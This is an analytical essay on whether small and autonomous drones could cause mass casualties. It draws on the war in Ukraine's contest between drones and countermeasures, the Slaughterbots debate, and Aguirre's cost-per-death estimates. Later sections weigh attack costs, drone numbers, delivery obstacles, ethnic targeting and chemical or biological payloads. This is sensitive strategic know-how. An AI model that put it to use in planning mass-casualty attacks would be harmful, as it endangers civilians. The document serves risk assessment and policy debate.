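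Long-range nuclear missiles fit the argument from countermeasures less well. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and almost seventy years later no country can reliably stop a large attack. The United States has a few dozen ground-based interceptors, designed to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea, while Russia deploys well over a thousand warheads. A warhead crosses space at several kilometers a second, and light decoys follow the same path because there is no air to slow them, so the defender struggles to tell decoys from warheads. Even a defense that stopped 95% of 1,000 warheads would let 50 through, and each could destroy much of a city.

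States have relied on deterrence instead. The political scientist James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), even says that nuclear weapons favor the defense. This makes sense if the balance is about conquering territory, since few governments would invade a country that could destroy them in return. But a balance that favors defense in this sense can still leave a whole population unprotected if deterrence fails.

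Small drones are more like bombers than like nuclear missiles. They fly slowly enough for guns to hit them, they carry little explosive, and a defense that stops 90% of them saves most of the people it protects. Countermeasures are therefore more promising against drones than against nuclear missiles, but War on the Rocks observes that attempts to forecast changes in the offense-defense balance have often failed. Baldwin's forecast is one example, and a confident forecast that countermeasures will always come is no more reliable.

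### What drones had changed by 2022

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied the fighting in Syria, western Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over, and argued that drones had not transformed war. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many people thought they had, mainly because of Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020.

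Calcara and colleagues describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. An aircraft tries to avoid detection long enough to strike, while air defenses try to find it without exposing themselves. Drones were part of the same contest. Air defenses and electronic warfare could bring drones down, and drones needed support from other forces to be effective. They did the most damage to armies that were bad at hiding and finding.

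That was a reasonable account of wars in which the best-known drones were fairly large and expensive. Since then, both sides in Ukraine have turned to large numbers of disposable drones and expect to lose many of them. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia has often lost more than 75% of its long-range drones while trying to wear down Ukraine's defenses. The contest between hiding and finding has continued, as Calcara and colleagues would expect, but their confidence in electronic warfare now looks less justified.

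### Jamming and the drone on a cable

The most common attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Ordinary FPV drones send video and receive commands by radio, so both sides learned to jam the signal. Drone makers then looked for ways to overcome the jamming. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes equipment that lets operators switch among six radio bands, and a reconnaissance drone that navigates by recognizing landmarks below it.

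Russia also responded to jamming with fiber-optic drones, which unwind a thin cable as they fly and send all their signals through it, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* dates their first use to spring 2024. Russian sources in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) give 13 August 2024 for the first combat use of one model. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, places their first appearance at scale in the same month, after Ukrainian troops had crossed into Russia's Kursk region. The dates may not conflict, because an army can try out a weapon months before using it widely.

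Ukraine was slow to respond. According to CEPA, Kyiv at first saw no need for such drones. The Kyiv Independent credits the drones with a role in Russia's recapture of Kursk and with devastating supply routes along the whole front. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 they made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Ukraine had successfully copied the weapon, but doing so doesn't stop the enemy from using it.

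Defenses against fiber-optic drones are still rather improvised. Channel 24's *Украина нашла новое применение для дронов на оптоволокне*, relaying Business Insider, reports that some soldiers carry scissors and cut any cable they see. The cables can also snag and break, and the drones fly more slowly than ordinary FPVs. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's fiber-optic drones dodge jamming, but Ukraine hunts them* reports that Ukraine looks for the drones with heat and sound sensors.

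In October 2026, about two and a half years after CEPA's date for the first use of fiber-optic drones, Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* described a Ukrainian fence that snags and cuts their cables. Chapple's Romanian version, *„Sârmă ghimpată inteligentă"*, makes clear that it is the developer who says the fence is already in use at the front. The fence hasn't ended the problem. On 19 November, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Russia was expanding its use of the Molniya, another drone with a cable.

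The price of cable may limit these drones more than any defensive weapon has. Demand from the war and from data centers has raised the cost of good fiber from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometer, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Cable for a drone with a 30-kilometer range can now cost almost $1,000. Some manufacturers are therefore returning to wireless control, including satellite terminals that cost about $300, which makes their drones vulnerable to jamming again.

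### How much of this is autonomous

Software can also get around jamming. A pilot can pick a target and let the drone recognize and follow it over the last stretch, so losing the signal no longer ruins the attack. Such a drone isn't fully autonomous, because a person selects the target.

Most drones in Ukraine are far from fully autonomous. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told 80,000 Hours that they are mostly under remote control and don't really cooperate with one another, so their attacks are mass attacks rather than swarms. He also said that armies have rarely used automated air defenses in their automatic mode in combat.

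There are a few claims that drones have attacked with full autonomy. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and other weapons had "hunted down" retreating fighters, and described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon. But the panel didn't establish that the drone had chosen its own targets there or that it had killed anyone. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker, which had a commercial interest in the claim, told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale.

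Such claims are hard to verify, because a wreck or a video rarely shows whether a person approved the attack. A News notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved. A few attacks may well have been fully autonomous, but no investigator appears to have publicly confirmed one in which the machine chose a person and killed them.

Countermeasures in Ukraine have mostly faced drones that people steer or send to coordinates they've chosen. Radio jamming wouldn't stop fully autonomous drones, and an army could launch more of them than it had pilots. But they might be easier to fool, since no pilot would be watching for decoys. Today's interception rates don't show whether autonomy would make drones harder or easier to stop overall.

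### Cheap interceptors against the Shahed

The longest contest has been over the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that carries about 40 kilograms of explosive up to 2,000 kilometers and blows itself up at its target. Russia began importing Shaheds in 2022 and later produced its own. The basic model has a piston engine and flies at less than 200 kilometers an hour, so Ukraine can shoot it down with machine guns on trucks or aircraft. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) lists these methods along with jamming, which it describes as becoming less effective.

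Guns can't cover everything, and missiles are far too expensive to use against Shahed drones. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts the price of an American Patriot interceptor missile at over $3 million and that of a Shahed at as little as $35,000. At those prices, Ukraine spends about 85 times as much as Russia each time it fires a Patriot at a Shahed. This became a serious problem after September 2024, when Russia raised its launches from about 200 a week to more than 1,000, according to CSIS.

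Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which chase other drones. It began working on them in 2024 and had them in wide use by autumn 2025, according to Euronews (2026). Wide use came about three years after the first Shaheds arrived and a year after the big increase in launches. By March 2026, Ukraine's air force credited interceptor drones with a third of the aerial targets it destroyed. Ukraine's commander-in-chief credited them with more than 70% of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv in February.

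A typical interceptor such as the Sting costs about $2,300, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). At that price, Ukraine could use fifteen of them against one $35,000 Shahed and still spend less than Russia did. This leaves out the cost of radar and crews, but the ratio is far better for the defender than the Patriot's.

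Some attack drones cost less than the interceptors used against them. One Ukrainian expert put the price of a basic Molniya, a Russian attack drone that operates near the front, at about $1,500 in May 2026. A $2,300 interceptor may still be worth using if the Molniya is about to destroy a truck or kill several people.

Russia also had reasons to keep launching drones when most of them failed. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that Shaheds hit their targets less than 10% of the time and were still the most cost-effective weapon in Russia's long-range arsenal. At a 10% success rate, one hit takes ten drones and costs $350,000. The attacks also use up Ukrainian ammunition and frighten the population almost every night.

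### The jet engine and a second catch-up

In May 2026, Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, and Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95%, according to the Kyiv Independent. If the contest had ended there, it would have been a strong example of a countermeasure overtaking a weapon.

Russia then put jet engines on its drones. The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, a Reuters report, cites Ukrainian military data showing that launches of these faster drones rose from about 450 in June to 2,850 in August. They fly at 240 to 500 kilometers an hour. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Shahed Drones* (2026) gives the top speed of some interceptors as nearly 200 miles (about 320 kilometers) an hour, so many of the jet drones could outrun those interceptors.

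Ukraine had anticipated the problem of Russia's jet-powered drones, and eight Ukrainian companies had said the previous winter that their fast interceptors were ready. Combat proved them wrong, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*. When the army tested a new generation of interceptors in July, many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometers an hour, and some crashed into fields and forests. Military aircraft did much of the intercepting, but they were running short of missiles, so pilots increasingly used cannons and risked flying into the debris.

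Ukraine could still shoot the jets down with expensive missiles, but Vivdych (2026) explains in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that the jets threatened the cheap layer of defense that makes the rest affordable. Russia only had to defeat the countermeasure that Ukraine could afford to use every night.

The defense has since recovered part of the loss. Ukraine's General Staff reported that Ukrainian forces destroyed 66% of jet drones in October (UA.News, *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026*, 2026) and 77.4% in the week of 22 to 28 November (UNN, *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*).

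| Period in 2026 | Drones | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | All long-range drones, mostly piston-engine | nearly 7,500 | about 95% at the peak | about 375 | Kyiv Independent |
| October | Conventional Shaheds | about 2,600 | 89% | about 280 | UA.News |
| October | Jet drones | about 3,900 | 66% | about 1,330 | UA.News |
| 22–28 November | Conventional Shaheds and decoys | about 785 | 91% | about 70 | UNN |
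| 22–28 November | Jet drones | 1,126 | 77.4% | 255 | UNN |

The rounded October launch figures and nearly all the numbers in the "not stopped" column were calculated from the published totals and rates. The categories differ slightly between periods, and a drone that wasn't stopped didn't necessarily hit anything. Almost all the data come from Ukraine's armed forces, which are a party to the war and may overstate their success.

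Even so, the difference between May and October is too large for these problems to explain easily. Russia launched about 1,000 fewer drones in October than in May, but roughly four times as many got past the defenses. A fall in the interception rate from 95% to 75% raises the share getting through from one in twenty to one in four.

The jet drones also suggest that military danger does not always grow with autonomy. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, told Reuters that they were dangerous mainly because operators could change their route and altitude in flight. Officials and analysts think someone manually guided the drone that hit the office of the head of Ukraine's security service in September.

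Automation may help the defense more at this stage. A slow interceptor can hit a fast drone by meeting it head-on, but software has to predict the drone's path precisely. Cherevashenko said some head-on interceptions had already succeeded, both with automated guidance and with human pilots. But an interceptor commander warned that Russia was fitting drones with sensors that detect an approaching object and automatically make the drone accelerate.

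### Lasers and microwaves

Lasers and microwave weapons could change the cost of defense again, because they use electricity instead of ammunition. Ukraine's Sunray laser is far cheaper than Western equivalents, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026), but its combat record is unclear. Israel's defense ministry said in 2025 that its lasers had shot down dozens of Hezbollah's drones in the previous year's fighting. A laser usually has to stay on one drone for several seconds, and cloud or smoke weakens the beam, so a large attack could still overwhelm it.

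Microwave weapons may work better against large attacks, since one pulse can damage the electronics of every drone in its path. The American company Epirus said that its Leonidas weapon disabled 49 small drones at once in a demonstration in August 2025. If that worked in combat, it would weaken the saturation argument, which assumes that each shot stops at most one drone. But a manufacturer's demonstration is a much easier test than a war. These weapons also have a short range, so they might protect an airbase quite well but give a large city almost no protection.

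### The same drones in the Middle East

A countermeasure that works in one country may be unavailable in another. In April 2024, Iran sent about 170 drones and 150 missiles at Israel, which said that it and its allies had intercepted 99% of them. Israel had reason to overstate its success, but the light damage makes a very high rate believable. The drones took hours to arrive, and several air forces were waiting for them.

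The United States was less well prepared in the Persian Gulf in 2026. Iranian drones got through its sophisticated air defenses and did billions of dollars' worth of damage, according to the Kyiv Independent. Ukrainian specialists and interceptors then came to help protect American bases. Ukraine had already been using interceptor drones widely for months, but the United States hadn't adopted them in time, despite having the world's largest military budget.

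### Soldiers, cities and whole populations

The best interception rates near the front are now similar to those against conventional Shaheds. Ukraine's General Staff says it shot down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones (91%) between 29 October and 4 November 2026, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). The figures cover one week and don't show which defenses shot the drones down. By this count, more than 700 drones got through, about a hundred a day.

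Soldiers can partly protect themselves by digging in, spreading out, hanging nets over roads and moving only in bad weather. A city can't do most of these things, because people need electricity and hospitals in known places and go to work along known routes. In Kyiv, an overnight bombardment on 20 August 2026 killed 15 people, and drones killed two more during the day.

A drone can still kill people on the ground after it is shot down. According to UNN's report on the late November attacks, falling fragments killed a woman in Kyiv and injured four other people. Cities also face ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones can't stop. In November, President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was stopping about 70% of jet drones but was badly short of Patriot missiles to use against ballistic missiles, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). He said people were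 dying because of the shortage.

This record supports part of the argument from countermeasures. In every drone contest described here, the defenders found some countermeasure within a few years, and sometimes recovered much of their position within months. One side usually gained a temporary advantage, which fits Tabarrok's view better than the fear of an unstoppable drone. But people died before the defenders caught up, and by then the attacker often had the next version ready.

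The low share of drones that hit their targets also can't show what would happen if someone used drones to kill as many people as possible. Russia has used its drones against power stations, factories, troops and air defenses as well as homes, and has launched many of them to exhaust Ukraine's ammunition. The number of deaths per drone therefore depends on Russia's choice of targets as well as on Ukraine's defenses. An attacker who wanted to destroy a population would choose different targets and perhaps different payloads.

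Ukraine could survive the several months it took to get its new interceptors working because the drones killed a very small share of its people in that time. None of the drone wars so far has tested a defense against an attack meant to kill a whole population.

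## How many people autonomous weapons could kill

Nobody has yet used small drones to try to kill a whole population, so estimates of how many people they could kill rely on prices, production figures and comparisons with other weapons. These estimates suggest that a large state could make enough drones to kill a million people if defenses stopped few of them. Killing everyone would take more than eight thousand times as many drones, because the last survivors would be harder to reach than the first victims.

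### The Slaughterbots dispute

The best-known depiction of such an attack is *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film that the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017, during United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons. Longreads describes the film's weapon as a palm-sized drone that recognizes faces and carries three grams of explosive. In the film, militaries build the drones, terrorists obtain them, and mass killings follow around the world. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the film, said he wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

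Paul Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), answered a month later. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film great propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes the four assumptions he found in it, which amount to these:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
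2. Nobody will have an effective defense against them.
3. Governments won't be able to keep military weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists will be able to carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from "questionable" to "completely fanciful", and said that chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. He doubted the scale of the film's attacks more than the technology, and accepted that nobody can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

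Russell replied with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces at length. Their main point was that an attack with thousands of piloted drones needs thousands of pilots, whereas a few people could launch any number of drones that find their own targets. They pointed to the Switchblade, a small American attack drone that was already in mass production and came with a launcher for several at once. They expected production to rise sharply once such drones became autonomous, and thought the drones would probably end up cheaper than AK-47 rifles. They thought Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion was probably enough to buy millions of them.

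They also doubted that governments could develop defenses quickly. Britain had strong reason to find a countermeasure to German bombers during the Blitz, but after nine months and 40,000 sorties, its countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective. The Blitz shows that a threatened country can fail to stop an attack, but it is weaker evidence that such an attack would kill many people. Although nearly every bomber got through, the Blitz killed roughly one civilian per sortie, because shelters, evacuation and inaccurate bombing kept the number down.

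In his final response, introduced by CNAS (2018), Scharre said that he and his critics agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions would react. *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) mentioned two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker. Scharre predicted larger attacks with more autonomous drones, but thought it unlikely that such groups could ever carry out attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

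The Syrian attack shows how limited such drones still were. They were made of plywood and tape, and Russia said it had destroyed or disabled all of them and that no one was hurt. The group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an expensive air-defense launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation.

Since then, governments have started to mass-produce small explosive drones, as the film assumed, but mainly for use against soldiers. Production boomed while people were still flying nearly all the drones, whereas Russell and his colleagues had expected autonomy to cause the boom. Defenses have been partly effective.

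The assumption about terrorists has held up worst. Ukraine's security service spent about a year and a half preparing its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used 117 drones, and few terrorist groups have comparable resources. Aguirre himself later agreed, in the comments under an essay he published in 2020, that smaller states making or buying the weapons are the far greater risk for attacks with more than a thousand casualties. He added that weapons sold to states can end up with other groups.

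### Aguirre's price for a death

In that essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre estimated what a mass attack would cost. He suggested that a factory could plausibly make slaughterbots for $100 each with near-future technology. He then doubled the price to cover delivery and supposed that half the drones would kill someone:

cost per death = price of a drone × 2 ÷ share of drones that kill = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

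At that price, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Aguirre compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000. He concluded that the drones would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons to make and deliver, and far cheaper to develop.

The table extends his formula to other cases. In the last two columns, defenses stop 90% of the drones, and half of the rest kill someone. Only the $40 million figure is Aguirre's.

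| Deaths | Drones, no defenses | Cost, no defenses | Drones, 90% stopped | Cost, 90% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | 2 million | $400 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | 20 million | $4 billion |
| 8 billion | 16 billion | $3.2 trillion | 160 billion | $32 trillion |

If 90% of the drones are stopped, the cost per death rises from $400 to $4,000. A rich state could still afford to kill a million people at that price. Killing everyone at $400 per death would cost $3.2 trillion, only a little more than the roughly $2.7 trillion the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024, so if drones can't cause extinction, money isn't the main reason.

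The $100 price may be too low. Armies in Ukraine pay about $500 for a typical small attack drone and another $500 or so for a module that lets it follow a target after losing its signal, according to Choussat (2026). At $500 a drone, a death costs $2,000 without defenses and $20,000 if defenses stop 90% of the drones. The price could also fall a lot, since nobody has yet tried to mass-produce a drone designed only to kill unprotected people.

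The formula also leaves out most of the difficulties of carrying out an attack. By Aguirre's figures, Islamic State's $2 billion would have bought ten million drones, enough to kill five million people. It never came close to either number, although it wanted drones and carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul. It would have needed factories, parts and skilled workers, and would have had to hide them from the air forces bombing it.

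### Why twice as many drones might not kill twice as many people

The formula assumes that every death costs the attacker the same amount, but the first deaths would probably cost the least. At the start of a surprise attack, nobody has been warned and some people are in crowds outdoors. When later drones arrived, the streets would be emptier and doors would be closed.

A commenter on Aguirre's essay thought this would happen within minutes. He said the cheapest micro-drones had a range of only about 100 meters, and that consumer drones able to fly several kilometers cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Drones released from one shipping container at 20 kilometers an hour would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometers away. By then, the explosions would have alerted the city, and most people are inside buildings or vehicles at any given moment. He also doubted that a non-state group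 could produce hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones.

Limited battery life is one of the stronger parts of this objection. According to Hambling (2025), the Phantom 1, the quadcopter that began the consumer drone boom, could fly for just 15 minutes when it came out. According to Choussat, an attack drone carrying explosives still usually flies for only about 15 minutes, although it carries much more weight. A 30-gram reconnaissance drone can fly for about half an hour, but it has no weapon.

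Aguirre replied that the commenter's scenario was highly speculative. It assumed defenders would prepare at every vulnerable place while the attackers' drones hardly improved. The commenter answered that if attackers' technology improves, defenders' technology should too. Neither had data on an attack of this kind.

The closest real case is in Kherson, a Ukrainian city across a river from Russian positions. A United Nations commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian operators had deliberately used small drones to hunt civilians there and in nearby towns, and that this was a crime against humanity. The attacks had killed almost 150 people in about ten months, a tiny share of the population. The operators flew far fewer drones than a mass attack would involve, and many residents had already left, so Kherson doesn't show what millions of drones would do. But it suggests that people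 who know about the danger are much harder to kill than Aguirre's formula implies.

Choussat makes the best case that shelter would fail. He argues that killing civilians indiscriminately takes less skill than fighting an army, because a drone doesn't have to tell friends from enemies or find the weak point of a tank. He also thinks drones could land and wait, so short battery life wouldn't end the attack. Many people would die at first, but more would die in the following weeks because nobody could safely go out for food or medical care. The total could then be far higher than the number the drones hit directly.

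He doubts that a city could protect itself. Nets have gaps, buildings block the microwaves that might disable the drones, and small drones are hard to pick out on radar. Drones near the Ukrainian front have made it very dangerous to bring in supplies or evacuate the wounded, which gives his argument some support. But nobody has besieged a large city in this way, and soldiers and residents would be destroying the waiting drones the whole time.

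Repeating the attack elsewhere would be harder still. The July 2026 LessWrong discussion *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* includes the objection that each shipment of drones would probably cost millions of dollars, and that countries would react to the first ones they found by tightening their borders and bombing the group responsible. The writer was more worried about places near a border or coast, which an attacker could reach from a truck or ship outside the country.

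Other changes could lower the cost per death. Prices usually fall as production grows, and Aguirre points out that physics would allow drones as small as gnats. Maas and colleagues are skeptical of such tiny weapons, because limits on power, range and payload would probably leave them useful for little more than reconnaissance. They also consider larger drones that could each kill dozens or thousands of people. An attacker would need fewer of these drones, but would also need a large supply of powerful munitions.

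Nobody knows whether these effects would roughly cancel out in an attack on one city, but the rising cost matters much more for extinction. Billions of people live in towns and villages, some of them on remote islands or in mountains hundreds of kilometers from any likely target, and they would have weeks or months of warning. A price based on people in a crowded city is almost useless for estimating what it would cost to find them all.

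### Could drones kill a million people?

In the most careful published assessment of mass attacks, Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons will soon reach the paper's threshold of a million deaths across several regions.

Maas and colleagues also considered terrorist attacks on infrastructure. Drones might strike nuclear power plants, shipping canals or farming regions, and the indirect effects could spread much further than the explosions. Drone attacks might also interrupt a future program to cool the climate, which could make temperatures rebound quickly. Maas and colleagues found it unclear whether any of this would kill a million people, and noted that an attacker wouldn't necessarily need autonomous weapons for such attacks.

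Maas and colleagues began their analysis of states with cost. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, a Minuteman III missile with three warheads $48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million. If each warhead killed 200,000 people, as in Aguirre's San Francisco example, the cost per death would be about $80 with the Minuteman and between $90 and $265 with the North Korean weapon. This simple comparison leaves out the billions a country spends developing nuclear weapons. They concluded that drones would probably be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so". Drones might still attract a state that can't get nuclear material.

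Production seemed a more serious obstacle. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by the defense information company Janes that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. By comparison, consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, and forecasters expected sales of 9.6 million a year by 2030. Maas and colleagues wrote that if all consumer drone makers switched to making weapons, attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe could become possible. But they thought the small military market suggested that producing enough weapons would be difficult for the next decade or so, and possibly longer.

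They also listed ways they might be wrong. States could increase production quickly if they expected to fight a rival of similar strength, and in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Manufacturing could also become much cheaper.

### What the war in Ukraine did to the forecast

Production rose much faster than Janes expected. Ukraine's defense ministry said in 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. At that rate, Ukraine would buy more attack drones in a day than Janes had expected the world to buy in a decade. Vladimir Putin said Russia's forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, but *Autonomous Systems Wage War* also puts the number of drones the two countries have deployed in the millions, and reports that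 commanders blame them for up to 70 or 80% of casualties.

Janes may not have been badly wrong about the aircraft it had in mind. In 2019, "attack drone" usually meant a large military aircraft such as the Reaper, not a racing drone carrying a bomb. The cheap drones in Ukraine came largely from the consumer industry that Maas and colleagues had mentioned as the exception.

China has the most room to increase production. Its companies dominate the market for consumer drones and make many of the motors, batteries and electronics that both Russia and Ukraine use. China doesn't publish how many attack drones its military buys, but an industry that already supplies both sides of the largest drone war could presumably supply China's military too.

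The number of drones needed is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt that a large state could kill a million people with them. On Aguirre's figures, the state would need two million drones, less than half the number Ukraine planned to buy in a year.

However, the same war is a reason to doubt Aguirre's 50% success rate. If half of the roughly six million drones in the Ukrainian plan and Putin's figure had each killed someone, three million people would have died. Outside estimates put the number of soldiers killed on both sides, by all weapons over the whole war, at several hundred thousand. This comparison is rough, because many of the drones targeted vehicles, some were only for reconnaissance, and soldiers protect themselves better than civilians could. Still, the real rate seems to have been well below one death for every two drones, even though pilots chose the targets.

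Other parts of Maas and colleagues' conclusion have held up better. They mentioned delivery only briefly, but it now looks like one of the biggest obstacles. Most small drones can fly only a few kilometers to a few tens of kilometers, so an attacker would have to get millions of them close to people in several regions of the world. Getting that many past military defenses would take a large number of aircraft, missiles or ships. Smuggling them in would mean hiding an operation thousands of times larger than Ukraine's attack on the airfields.

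Most of the states that could produce and deliver so many drones would also have little motive to use them, since they already have nuclear weapons, which kill faster and more reliably. Choussat agrees that autonomous drones would add little to a great power's arsenal, but he is more worried about smaller states that want a weapon to threaten their enemies with. He thinks chemical weapons are too hard to spread over a whole city, and biological weapons could spread back to the country that used them. A drone attack would stay within the city, but this also limits the death toll to the city's population, so a global catastrophe would require many such attacks.

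These obstacles mostly disappear when a government attacks its own population, since it already controls the roads and airspace. Kallenborn thinks "particularly nefarious states" might want drones for genocide, since people often identify ethnic groups by visible features that software could also learn to detect. Aguirre adds that targeting a particular group might ease the attackers' moral qualms about mass killing.

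Governments have killed on this scale with much simpler weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary people killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. Another genocide wouldn't require drones, but drones could make it possible with far fewer people willing to take part.

### Kallenborn's comparison with Hiroshima

In a study for the US Air Force, Kallenborn asks whether drone swarms count as weapons of mass destruction. The answer depends partly on how the term is defined, and an earlier researcher had found 20 definitions in use in the US government alone. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as a weapon that lets one person kill many others without an army. Kallenborn instead asks whether swarms share the features that make officials treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from other weapons.

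He concludes that only swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous qualify, because they could kill large numbers of people and, with the technology of 2020, couldn't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A swarm whose human operators choose the targets wouldn't qualify, since morally it would be like any other long-range weapon.

He argues that the largest swarms could match the destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not that of most modern nuclear weapons. He puts the deaths at about 90,000 to 146,000 in Hiroshima, including some 20,000 soldiers, and 39,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki. By Aguirre's formula, killing as many people as died in Hiroshima would take 180,000 to 292,000 drones if there were no defenses, and ten times as many if defenses stopped 90% of them.

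Nobody has flown a swarm near that size. Kallenborn's examples from the time are an American test of 103 unarmed drones and Chinese displays of about a thousand. He thinks the main limit on a swarm's size is the difficulty of managing the information its drones exchange. An attacker who only wants to kill civilians may not need the drones to coordinate, which would avoid this problem. But at Aguirre's success rate, even the Navy's imagined million drones would kill 500,000 people, half the threshold for a global catastrophe. If defenses stopped 90% of the drones, the rest would kill 50,000.

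Kallenborn also imagines 10,000 drones that each carry large bombs and missiles, which he says would meet virtually any threshold for mass casualties. He is right, but such a fleet would resemble a very large air force more than the cheap swarms in *Slaughterbots*. It would need expensive aircraft, bases and huge stocks of munitions.

He thinks swarms work less well as a deterrent. A country that threatens its enemies with drones has to worry that the drones won't get through, and defenses against drones are far more common than defenses against nuclear weapons. One inventory he cites listed 537 counter-drone systems on the market. But many of those systems guard airports or military bases, and he expects civilians to have little or no protection.

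Swarms could count as weapons of mass destruction without being able to kill a million people. Chemical weapons are accepted as weapons of mass destruction, yet by Kallenborn's figures they killed about 90,000 people in the whole of the First World War.

### What would have to change

Alexey Turchin has set out conditions under which drones could cause a global catastrophe. According to Maas and colleagues, he thinks more advanced technologies such as artificial general intelligence would have to arrive late, since they might otherwise make drones a minor concern. Drones would have to cost very little, perhaps less than $1 each. Defenses would also have to fall behind, and militaries around the world would have to accept large drone attacks as a strategic weapon.

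These conditions are only partly in place. Defenses have fallen behind for months at a time and then caught up. Armies now use small drones in enormous numbers, mostly on and near the battlefield. But a $500 drone costs at least 500 times as much as the ones Turchin has in mind.

At $1 a drone, Aguirre's formula gives $4 a death, or $32 billion to kill everyone on Earth. More than a dozen countries spend that much on their armed forces every year. Even at that price, Turchin doubts that drones would threaten humanity's survival, though he thinks they could contribute to the collapse of civilization in a worldwide war. So his judgment can't depend on price alone, and the difficulty of reaching everyone seems a better reason for it.

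In earlier work with David Denkenberger, Turchin was somewhat more worried. They argued that enough drones could cause a global catastrophe, and that a mistaken command to an autonomous army might do similar damage. But they thought widespread instability was more likely than destruction on that scale.

### Drones with chemical or biological weapons

All these estimates are for drones armed with bullets or explosives. Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek have suggested that swarms could also deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Maas and colleagues think such an attack is perhaps still unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, but they say this depends on how potent the agent is and that the research is very preliminary.

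If drones carried a chemical weapon, the death toll would still depend on how much of it an attacker could make and deliver, because it harms only the people it reaches. But a contagious disease spreads from person to person, so stopping 90% of the drones carrying it might save nobody.

A 1969 United Nations study estimated that causing one civilian casualty per square kilometer would cost about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Maas and colleagues warn that these figures are probably badly out of date. They are also theoretical, and Kallenborn notes that chemical and biological weapons rarely kill as many people as they could in theory, because wind, temperature and humidity make them unreliable.

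In the worst case, most of the danger would come from the pathogen. The commenter on Aguirre's essay objected that drones aren't special in being able to carry weapons of mass destruction, since missiles, bombers and torpedoes can too. That's a fair point about states that already have bombers and missiles, but it is less convincing for groups that don't, since drones might give them a means of delivery. Still, a group that had made a highly contagious and deadly pathogen would already have done the hardest part, and counter-drone defenses would do little to stop an outbreak once it had begun.

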